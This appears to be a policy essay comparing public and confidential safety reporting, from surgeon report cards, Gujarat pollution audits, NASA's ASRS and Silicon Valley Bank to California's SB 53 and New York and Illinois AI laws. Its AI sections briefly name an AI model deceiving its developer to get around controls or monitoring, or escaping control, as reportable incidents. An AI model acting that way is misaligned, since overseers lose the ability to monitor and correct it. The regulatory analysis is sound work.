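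If Christensen and colleagues are right, a record can be more or less public. Many of the stapler reports in the FDA's public database were easy to miss, and in the economic models of silence, companies conceal more when readers pay less attention. An agency that publishes its files in an obscure database may therefore get little of the benefit of publicity.

### Surgeons and the sickest patients

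Publicity gives people a reason to improve what the public sees, which may not be what the public needs. New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on how the patients of individual hospitals or surgeons fared after heart bypass surgery. Patients could use them to find a better surgeon, but surgeons could also improve their scores by operating on healthier people.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 people a year. Ninety have a 2 percent chance of dying from the operation, and the other ten are so ill that their chance is 20 percent. On average 3.8 patients die, a rate of 3.8 percent. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest, the death rate falls to 2 percent. But if those ten receive drugs instead and 30 percent of them die, total deaths rise from 3.8 to 4.8, even though the surgeon's published record has improved. Adjusting the death rate for how ill the patients are can reduce the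 incentive to turn away the sickest, but only if the adjustment accounts for what the surgeon can see at the bedside.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this behaviour in national data on patients in Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They compared patients at risk of heart surgery in the two states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards were introduced. According to a University of Bristol summary of the study, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not count.

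The report cards also improved the matching of patients to hospitals. But on balance patients used more medical resources and had worse outcomes, especially sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards reduced the welfare of patients and society, at least in the short run. They studied elderly patients and one kind of surgery, so hospitals may have responded differently for other patients. Hospitals may also have adapted later.

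Publicity, rather than measurement, caused this harm. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) cites this study and another by Chen and Meinecke as evidence that both quality improvements and patient selection occur when the public can see the results. An agency that kept the scores private might have avoided the patient selection, but it might also have lost the improvements.

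Water suppliers were less able to distort their results in this way because they could not turn away customers whose water was hard to clean, though they could still choose how many samples to take. The risk is greatest when the party being judged controls which cases count. For example, a developer that chooses its own safety tests could improve a published score by dropping the hardest ones. Keeping the score confidential weakens that motive only if the official who reads it has no power over the developer, and such an official is not much use. Having someone else choose the tests addresses the problem more directly, whoever sees the results.

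### Auditors whom the factory did not choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who controlled the evidence but not who received it. Since 1996 the state's most polluting factories have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. The auditors send their findings to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

The board could strike off an auditor for a false report, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. But the factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the next contract. Before the study, auditors and factory managers said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300. Measuring the pollution properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were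 evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and mostly gave them only a formal review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 factories. Half, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once:

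- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors more, up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate 35,000.

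Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports in each group with the engineers' measurements from the same pipes and chimneys.

| Share of readings within the legal limit (approximate) | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned, paid and checked the auditor |
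|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 85% | 67% |
| Engineers' repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, 44 percent of readings were over the limit, but auditors reported only 15 percent of readings as over it, so the regulator missed about two-thirds of the violations. Under the new system, it missed about one in seven. Most of the false reports had put pollution just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. For one air pollutant, 73 percent of the auditors' reports under the old system fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' measurements.

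Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. They reported higher pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the change did not simply come from hiring auditors who were more honest.

About six months after the last audit visits, an independent survey found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Some of the difference in average pollution comes from a few extremely polluted factories in the comparison group, and the difference falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the researchers cap the top 1 percent of readings.

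The dirtiest factories responded most because accurate reports put them at risk of serious penalties, while other factories had little reason to change. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in less than 10 percent of cases. When they found more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent.

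This is the best available evidence that a closed channel between auditor and regulator can work. Accurate reports to an official who was willing to punish were enough to change what factories did. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups of factories differed at the start, and the repeat measurements show how accurate the auditors were. The researchers also measured pollution itself, so the result does not depend on what anyone reported. The audits went to the same recipients in both groups, so new readers cannot explain the improvement.

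But the experiment does not show which of the changes mattered. The researchers introduced most of them together because they expected each to fail without the others. An auditor given only higher pay, for example, could take the money and keep inventing results. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize it separately. They also warn that the engineers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer.

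Independent auditors could not correct the regulator's records on factories that never submitted an audit. In each year, about 30 percent of the factories under the new system filed none, and the rate under the old system was similar. Some of these factories had closed and others had reason to think the rule did not apply to them, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty factories were less likely to file.

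The channel was also more open than an ordinary confidential one, because researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard assigned the auditors and then published how badly the old system had worked. Without these outsiders, the regulator would have had to decide for itself to test its auditors. The regulator in Gujarat had believed for years that the reports were unreliable, but the old rules stayed in place.

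### Combining publicity and independence

None of these studies changed both who saw the evidence and whether it was collected independently, so none can show whether publicity makes independence unnecessary, or the reverse. The studies' starting conditions give a partial answer. Government inspectors had found the workplace violations that OSHA publicised and had issued the citations in the mine records, so publicity improved safety where independent evidence already existed. Water suppliers collected their own samples, and some manipulated the count. If Gujarat's old audits had been published, residents would have read that 85 percent of readings were within the limit, when the true share was 56 percent.

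Independence therefore seems to matter first when a developer can shape its own results. Even when officials have accurate evidence, publicity can influence people the officials never reach, as Johnson found with neighbouring employers. The studies of water, workplaces and mines are hard to reconcile with the argument that the public need not see what the regulator already knows. But those studies measured the effect of publishing a short summary or a list of violations, so they do not show that a company must publish its full technical file to get the same result.

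### Frequent violations and rare disasters

All of these studies count things that happen often. Among 1,000 water suppliers, a fall from 119 violations to 80 in a year is unlikely to be due to chance if the violations are independent. Suppose instead that 20 companies each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and that publicity would halve that chance. The chance of no disaster in ten years would be about 13 percent without publicity and 37 percent with it. Whether a disaster happened in those ten years would therefore be only weak evidence of whether publicity had worked.

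Companies and their critics, like researchers, have difficulty measuring protection against rare disasters. A water supplier can see every year whether its repairs have reduced violations, and an investor can compare a mine's citations from one report to the next. But a company with weak protection against a rare disaster may have a clean record for years, and publishing that record would reassure people who ought to worry. The 737 MAX had a clean record until its first crash in October 2018.

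Johnson's mechanism also allows too much harm when the risk is a disaster. Employers can learn from a neighbour's fine to fix a missing guard rail, with little harm to anyone else. But if companies learn to prevent a catastrophe only by reading about the first one, hundreds of people may have died by then.

Regulators can still count events that make a disaster more likely, such as a failed component or a filter that lets through a dangerous request. In the invented case of the AI company, regulators can count four failures in ten tests just as they count readings above a pollution limit, and another team can repeat the tests to check whether the first team reported the results honestly. But the link between such failures and a disaster may be uncertain, and a company judged on the count may reduce the failures without reducing the danger.

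Gujarat's auditors became more accurate partly because engineers could return to the same chimney within weeks and measure it again. An auditor of a rare hazard may have to estimate whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million, and no repeat measurement will show which estimate was correct. The regulator therefore cannot pay auditors for accuracy, though it can check whether they examined the right documents and ran the right tests.

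## Reporting systems that depend on confidentiality

Near misses can warn of rare disasters, because far more flights come close to an accident than have one. But often only the crew knows about a near miss, and a pilot who reports it may be confessing to a mistake. Bank regulators have a different problem, because news that a bank is weak can cause it to fail. Defenders of disclosing evidence only to regulators make three separate arguments: people tell officials more if nobody else will find out, publishing some evidence would cause harm, and companies would lose secrets to their competitors.

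### How a pilot's mistake becomes a public lesson

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

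The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. As AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains, the agency recognised that pilots would not trust a programme run by the people who could punish them. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens to a report:

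1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes the event on a form. A strip on the form holds the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They forward any report of a crime to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and any report of an accident to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. These reports keep the sender's name.
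3. If the report describes a hazard that someone should fix, the analysts can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation with the power to act.
4. The analysts group reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter to ask questions.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy.
6. The analysts remove all other identifying information, including the names of companies, as NASA (2021) notes. They add the finished report to a database that anyone can search.
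7. NASA destroys the original.

Fewer than 20 percent of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA also publishes extracts in a monthly newsletter for pilots, and it searches the database on request for airlines, government agencies and journalists.

The receipt from NASA protects a pilot if the FAA learns of a mistake in some other way, for example from a controller who saw it on radar. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot can prove that he or she reported the event to NASA within ten days. This protection applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

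Immunity explains some of the reporting that people credit to confidentiality. Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $10,000, and the FAA has a 10 percent chance of discovering a mistake on its own. Staying silent costs the pilot $1,000 on average, while confessing directly to the FAA could cost the full $10,000. With a confidential report but no immunity, the average cost would still be $1,000, so the pilot would gain nothing by reporting. Immunity reduces that cost to zero, which gives the pilot a selfish reason to report.

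### What the reports have changed

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the programme's early days. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,800 a month. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. Most reports come from pilots, who sent 6,113 of the 8,846 received in February 2026.

In AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA welcomes the 2023 surge in reports as a good sign. The number of reports alone cannot prove this, because 10,000 reports could come from 20,000 mistakes of which crews reported half, or from 100,000 of which they reported a tenth.

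NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Some led to small fixes. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could misread in bad weather. The FAA learned from another alert that pilots and controllers were using charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and arranged a correction. NASA says reports also contributed to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight.

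NASA makes these claims about its own programme and concedes that the accidents prevented "are unknowable". The system has covered the whole country since it opened, so researchers have no comparison group. Aircraft, training and warning systems also improved greatly over the same fifty years. The volume of reports is better evidence that people trust the system than that it has saved a particular number of lives.

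NASA is independent of the FAA's enforcement staff, but it depends on the FAA for funding and has no power to order repairs. The system is better at collecting reports of honest mistakes than at exposing deliberate concealment. An engineer may report a defect that a manufacturer has hidden, but the managers who hid it do not qualify for immunity and have no reason to write to NASA.

### Why bank ratings are secret

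American bank examiners grade each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). They assess its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risks, such as changes in interest rates. The examiners tell the bank its grades, but the law generally forbids the bank from publishing them.

Officials fear that publishing a bank's bad grade would start a run. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has 20 in cash and loans worth 90. It is sound because its assets exceed its debts by 10, but selling all the loans in a hurry would raise only 70. The bank can repay everyone as long as customers withdraw no more than 55. Beyond that point, the losses on hurried sales leave too little for the customers who waited. Each customer who expects a run therefore has a reason to withdraw first, even if the bank was sound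 before the run began.

The second reason for secrecy is to encourage candour. Examiners can demand a bank's records by law, but they also want managers to discuss early doubts and unfinished plans, which managers might never write down if rivals and depositors could read them. Examiners may also write more bluntly when only the bank will see their letters.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) mainly served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as customers brought in deposits that were mostly too large for federal insurance to cover in full. The bank invested much of the money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on securities it had sold and said it wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the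 next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, the day California's banking regulator closed it.

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, was the main federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). Seven weeks after SVB failed, the Fed published a review, along with ratings and examination letters that it would normally have kept secret. Reg Report's *Fed set to release Silicon Valley Bank review findings Friday* (2023) quotes Michael Barr, the Fed's head of supervision, as saying the Fed was releasing them because SVB's failure had threatened the wider financial system. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) calls the release exceptional. Outsiders can therefore see how supervisors handled SVB, but not how they handled similar banks that survived.

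The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* reports that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. A supervisory finding is a formal notice that a bank must fix something.

| Date | What supervisors knew or did |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Rated the bank's liquidity "strong" and everything else "satisfactory", although it repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk |
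| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Told the bank that its interest-rate models were unreliable |
| 1 December 2022 | Warned senior Fed staff that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and that selling securities to meet further withdrawals could cause large losses |
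| February 2023 | Named the bank to the Fed's governing board as an example of "significant safety and soundness risks" |
| 10 March 2023 | Were still drafting an enforcement agreement when the bank failed |

SVB's supervisors therefore had much of the important evidence, unlike the FAA group that Boeing kept uninformed, but they were slow to act on it. In the autumn of 2021, according to the Federal Reserve, they considered giving the bank's governance a failing grade. They decided that they lacked support for it because another team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before, and they waited for another examination. The enforcement agreement took more than seven months to draft, partly because several offices had to approve it and partly because officials wondered whether the next examinations would add to it.

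Staff told the Fed's reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them. No written policy required this. Planned hours for supervising SVB fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing fast. The reviewers found no unethical behaviour by supervisors, so regulators can delay even without the kind of deal with a firm that Laffont and Tirole modelled. However, the reviewers were Fed staff themselves, though none had directly supervised SVB.

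In his introduction to the Federal Reserve's review (2023), Barr blamed the bank's managers and directors first, then criticised supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. A witness whose testimony the House Oversight Committee (2023) published argued instead that supervisors had been assertive, but about procedures and minor risks rather than the risks that destroyed the bank.

The list of findings partly supports this view. About half of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers. Six concerned liquidity, and only one, from November 2022, directly addressed interest-rate risk. A long list of unresolved problems, like a long application, can make urgent problems harder to notice. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance under which supervisors would look at future risks and relevant financial indicators.

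The Fed's internal checks did not catch the problem either. In 2022, staff at its headquarters rated the San Francisco office's supervision of large banks "Strong" and praised the SVB team. These staff also took part in decisions about SVB's ratings, even as they graded the office that supervised it. Outsiders could not compare the grade with the files.

Two reviews after the 2008 financial crisis had already described supervisors who deferred to banks, waited for consensus or failed to demand that banks fix problems quickly. According to the Federal Reserve, both reviews stayed largely within the Fed and nobody formally completed them. But secrecy cannot fully explain the repeated mistakes, because the inspector general published a similar criticism in 2011 after studying 35 failures of smaller banks.

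It is unclear whether publishing SVB's ratings would have helped. Until August 2022, they would have falsely reassured depositors that the bank's liquidity was strong. Publishing the downgrade might have pushed the bank to raise capital months earlier, or started the run months earlier. Supervisors might also have delayed the downgrade even longer if they had expected it to cause a panic. Secrecy did not prevent a run, because the bank's own announcement started one. The bank's published accounts already showed large unrealised losses, but investors did not know that supervisors had found its plans for a cash shortage inadequate.

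### Stress tests that officials published

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, the US Treasury announced that supervisors would test whether the country's 19 largest bank holding companies could survive a severe recession. *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C* (Ross, Rhee and Metrick, 2015) describes the aim as raising public confidence that banks had enough capital to absorb their losses. In May, officials therefore published each bank's projected losses and how much more capital it needed, although bank secrecy normally forbids such disclosure. Ten of the 19 needed more capital, about $75 billion in total.

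Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, in *The information value of the stress test and bank opacity*, examined how share prices responded to the stress test. They used an event study, which compares a share's movement around an announcement with the movement expected from the wider market's performance. If a bank's shares normally move in line with the market, and the market rises by 2 percent while the shares fall by 1 percent, the bank's "abnormal return" is minus 3 percent.

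Investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would have gaps, but they learned how large the gaps were from the published results. Among banks that investors expected to have similar gaps, those with larger actual gaps did worse. The study covered four events, starting with the announcement of the tests, as Morgan explains in a summary for the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2011). Both the results and an earlier clarification of the plan were good news for banks with gaps.

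These findings are compatible. Suppose investors expect each of two banks to need $10 billion, and the tests show that one needs $5 billion and the other $15 billion. The first bank's shares should rise even though it has a gap, and the second bank's should fall. If more banks are like the first, the results are good news for banks with gaps as a group.

The study shows that the results contained information, but it is harder to prove that they ended the panic. Morgan and his colleagues suggest that the tests helped, though other government measures were affecting banks at the same time. For example, the Treasury had promised capital to tested banks that could not raise it privately, so a bank with a published capital gap had a way to fill it. SVB, by contrast, announced that it needed money before it had raised it. In Goldstein and Leitner's model, full publication hurts weak banks because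 nobody will insure them, and in 2009 the government partly supplied that insurance.

The Fed went on to publish stress test results for large banks every year. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found that these disclosures also moved share prices, up for some banks and down for others, and increased trading. They found no evidence that investors stopped doing their own research, and more analysts began to follow the tested banks. Heitz and Wheeler describe the wider research, including studies of European tests, as mixed on how much investors learn. SVB failed in 2023, the year before its first Fed stress test was due.

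### Candour, danger and commercial value

The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is strongest for a pilot's account of a mistake that nobody else saw. The FAA would probably receive few of these accounts without a promise of confidentiality. The argument is weaker for results that a company must file by law, because the regulator can punish an omission. Confidentiality also does not guarantee that a company will be honest with itself or its supervisor. One SVB director frankly told supervisors that controls always lag behind growth, but the bank's managers adopted more lenient assumptions in their stress tests, which disguised some of the risk.

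How a safety report should be handled depends on which part of it would be dangerous to publish. For a bank, that part is the conclusion, because depositors may run after reading a single bad grade, but few would run because of a technical note about a model's assumptions. For the AI filter in the earlier example, it is the method of attack. The same is true of some biological tests, for which researchers have proposed giving different readers different levels of detail. When a government stops publishing its AI evaluations, as the United States has done, the public loses the results along with the methods.

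Commercial value is the weakest reason for secrecy in these cases. Before the TWA crash, another airline knew something that could have saved TWA's passengers, and competitors could not have used that knowledge to take its business. NASA now removes company names from reports, so airlines can share lessons without giving rivals material for advertisements, but passengers cannot use the database to choose a safer airline. In 2009 the government published each bank's capital gap by name, and the banks with unexpectedly large gaps lost value. Their shareholders lost money, but investors needed this information to decide where to put theirs.

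These systems also differ in whether they keep raw material secret, conclusions secret, or both.

| System | Raw material | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports | NASA removes names and destroys the originals | NASA publishes lessons and selected reports |
| Bank ratings | Supervisors keep the bank's records secret | Supervisors keep ratings and findings secret, except after a failure such as SVB's |
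| 2009 stress tests | Supervisors kept the banks' detailed loan data secret | Supervisors published losses and capital gaps for each bank |

Aviation shows that a reporting system can protect the people who report and still publish what they reported. A developer could similarly give officials an employee's full account of a near miss in confidence, and the officials could publish the hazard and the fix. But readers of a published conclusion have to trust whoever wrote it. Once NASA destroys an original report, nobody can check whether an analyst left out something important, or whether the 80 percent of reports missing from the database resemble those in it. NASA has little reason to slant its summaries, since it neither regulates airlines nor employs the pilots, but a supervisor that summarises its own files does, because the files may show that it acted too late.

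## What AI rules send to officials and what they publish

The Federal Reserve had years of ratings and examination letters on SVB before the bank failed. Governments have only recently begun to collect similar material about AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish some safety information and to send some to the state in confidence. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require both and take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union regulates developers that offer their models there, while the US and British governments test models that companies provide voluntarily.

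| Rule or practice | Who receives evidence | What they receive | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | Short reports of critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 |
| SB 53, internal use | The same office | Summaries of catastrophic risks from a developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Nothing |
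| SB 53, published documents | Everyone | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | By the model's release | Everything except redactions |
| RAISE Act | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The same two kinds of confidential report | 72 hours for incidents, 24 in imminent danger | As in California, with totals from 2028 and a list of large developers |
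| SB 315 | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | The same, plus a redacted yearly audit from 2028 | 72 hours for incidents, 24 in imminent danger | As in New York, with totals from 2029 and the redacted audit |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | A full report on each model, and reports of serious incidents | Normally by release; 2 to 15 days for incidents | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce risk |
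| US federal testing | Federal agencies | Models to test, at the government's request | 30 days before release | No assessments since June 2026 |
| UK testing | UK AISI | Models to test, by agreement | None in law | Selected findings |

### What California does not receive

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It requires the most of "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they look for and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use outside assessors. By the day they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role outsiders played in them, which they can do in a system card.

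This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model does this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

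The developer may redact parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But the law doesn't require it to send the full text to the state, so for a released model, officials start with the same redacted summary as the public.

The FDA held every antidepressant trial, while doctors saw a selection. Under SB 53, the company holds the complete results, and the state and the public both see only what it chose to summarise. Someone who suspects an omission cannot find it through a public-records request, because no agency has the omitted results.

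SB 53 would only partly help the bank in the earlier example, which saw six good tests and did not know about the four failures. The law forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, and publishing only the six passes might count as one. But the developer chooses the tests and how much detail to give, and the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The developer could write that testers "found some weaknesses in long conversations", and the bank could not tell whether this meant one failure in ten tests or four. If the weakness helped only with ordinary fraud, the developer would not have to mention it.

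Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is under 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. If a developer expects officials to discover an omission half the time, its expected fine is at most $500,000, so the fine alone would not deter the omission if delaying a release would cost more. Customers and investors may punish the omission more heavily if they learn of it.

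*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to check their claims. It argues that California should strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, so both have a stake in how the law develops.

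Checking is the weaker part of SB 53 so far. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no express power to test a model or demand a developer's data. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the office also has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the state report behind the law, told CalMatters that the law's effect will depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and the resources they get.

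### Which events a developer must report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

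Only the deception category covers an event that has not yet hurt anyone or destroyed property. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights but have not yet used them, the developer does not have to tell the state. It also does not have to report a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own and that costs $900 million but injures nobody, unless the model also deceived its developer. Pilots, by contrast, mostly write to NASA about mistakes that hurt nobody. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, made the scope of these definitions a practical question.

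The report can be very short. It includes the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. If the developer learns more afterwards, it "may" file an amended report, but SB 53 does not require one, whereas Cruise had to file a second report on its crash. New York and Illinois copied SB 53's optional wording.

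In an emergency, SB 53 requires the developer to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours and still report to the state within 15 days. The law also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, even if that rule doesn't require a report to California. If the office did this, the state might have to rely on federal officials to tell it about incidents. New York has a similar option but requires that the state receive copies of the reports.

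The office cannot tell when a developer has failed to report an incident, so it depends on employees to disclose the failure. According to LawAI, any employee in California who reasonably believes that a developer failed to report an incident may tell the authorities, and the developer may not retaliate. Employees whose work involves such incidents may also report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. These protections do not cover contractors or outside testing firms, which developers often use for safety work. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue.

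### Secret reports and anonymous totals

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' disclosures from public-records requests. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits. The Legislature's stated reason is that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

This is a good reason to keep a weakness secret until the developer repairs it, but the exemption covers the whole report and has no end date, so it still applies after the repair. Officials also don't have to release the parts of a report that can be separated from the sensitive material, as they would under the federal FOIA. The stated reason does not mention commercial harm, yet SB 53 requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets before they pass a report even to the Legislature.

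From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. As CalMatters points out, the public will not learn from it which models pose a threat. If one of six developers had three incidents in a year and the others had none, someone who reads only the total could only assume an average of half an incident each. A bank choosing among them still could not identify the safest supplier, and the five developers without incidents would look as risky as the sixth.

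If six companies report and all the incidents happened at one of them, publishing only the total may still put some pressure on that company. The other five could each announce that they had no incidents, and a false announcement would risk a penalty. By Grossman's reasoning, anyone who noticed that the sixth company had made no announcement would know the incidents happened there. This works only if people read the total and ask which companies had incidents. A published account of each incident would be more useful to engineers at other companies. NASA publishes such accounts with the airlines' names removed, but so few companies make frontier models that readers could probably identify the one involved.

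The public learns even less about models that a developer uses internally. The developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available for outsiders to use, and lending it for testing does not count. Until then, the state receives quarterly summaries and the public receives nothing, because the annual report covers only incidents. A company may use its most capable system for months before releasing it, or never release it.

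SB 53 therefore mainly helps keep regulators informed, and only about severe events and companies' internal use of their models. Its publication requirements offer some protection against selective disclosure to the public, but companies write the summaries themselves and no official has the material needed to check them.

### Shorter deadlines in New York, auditors in Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The developer therefore cannot wait for a long internal investigation to finish.

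New York's new office must also publish a list of the large developers that have registered with it. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers under California's SB 53 from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. Outsiders who do not know whom a law covers cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation. A list shows them which developers' documents to look for, just as a trial register shows which results to look for.

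Unlike its California counterpart, the New York office also has a general power to write new rules, including requirements to publish information after an incident. The exemption for incident reports remains, so for now the RAISE Act, like SB 53, mainly keeps the regulator informed. But New York officials could make the public record more complete without new legislation.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in the country to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Each year, a large developer must hire an outside firm and show it everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of any document the developer published with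 redactions. The developer may require the auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the developer may keep the permitted redactions even when officials ask for access to the audit. No audit provision requires the developer to give officials an unredacted copy. The drafters must have thought that officials might obtain one, however, because the law exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from records requests.

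The auditor may be the only outsider who sees the full evidence. The audit guards against a developer falsely telling both officials and the public that it follows its own framework, but it does not show whether the framework was strict enough. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, although it is not allowed to make the fee depend on the result.

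On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom approved two laws that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation. SB 813 sets up a process for qualifying organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation. A news report republished by his office describes the review system as voluntary, so developers can choose not to be assessed.

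The March 2026 draft of AB 1405 prohibited auditors from having conflicts of interest and from disclosing information without authorisation, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-generated summary. If developers can keep bad assessments private, customers cannot tell whether a company without a published assessment failed one or never asked for one, which is the problem Dye described. The two laws make good evidence easier to buy, but on their own they do not keep regulators informed or stop developers from publishing selectively.

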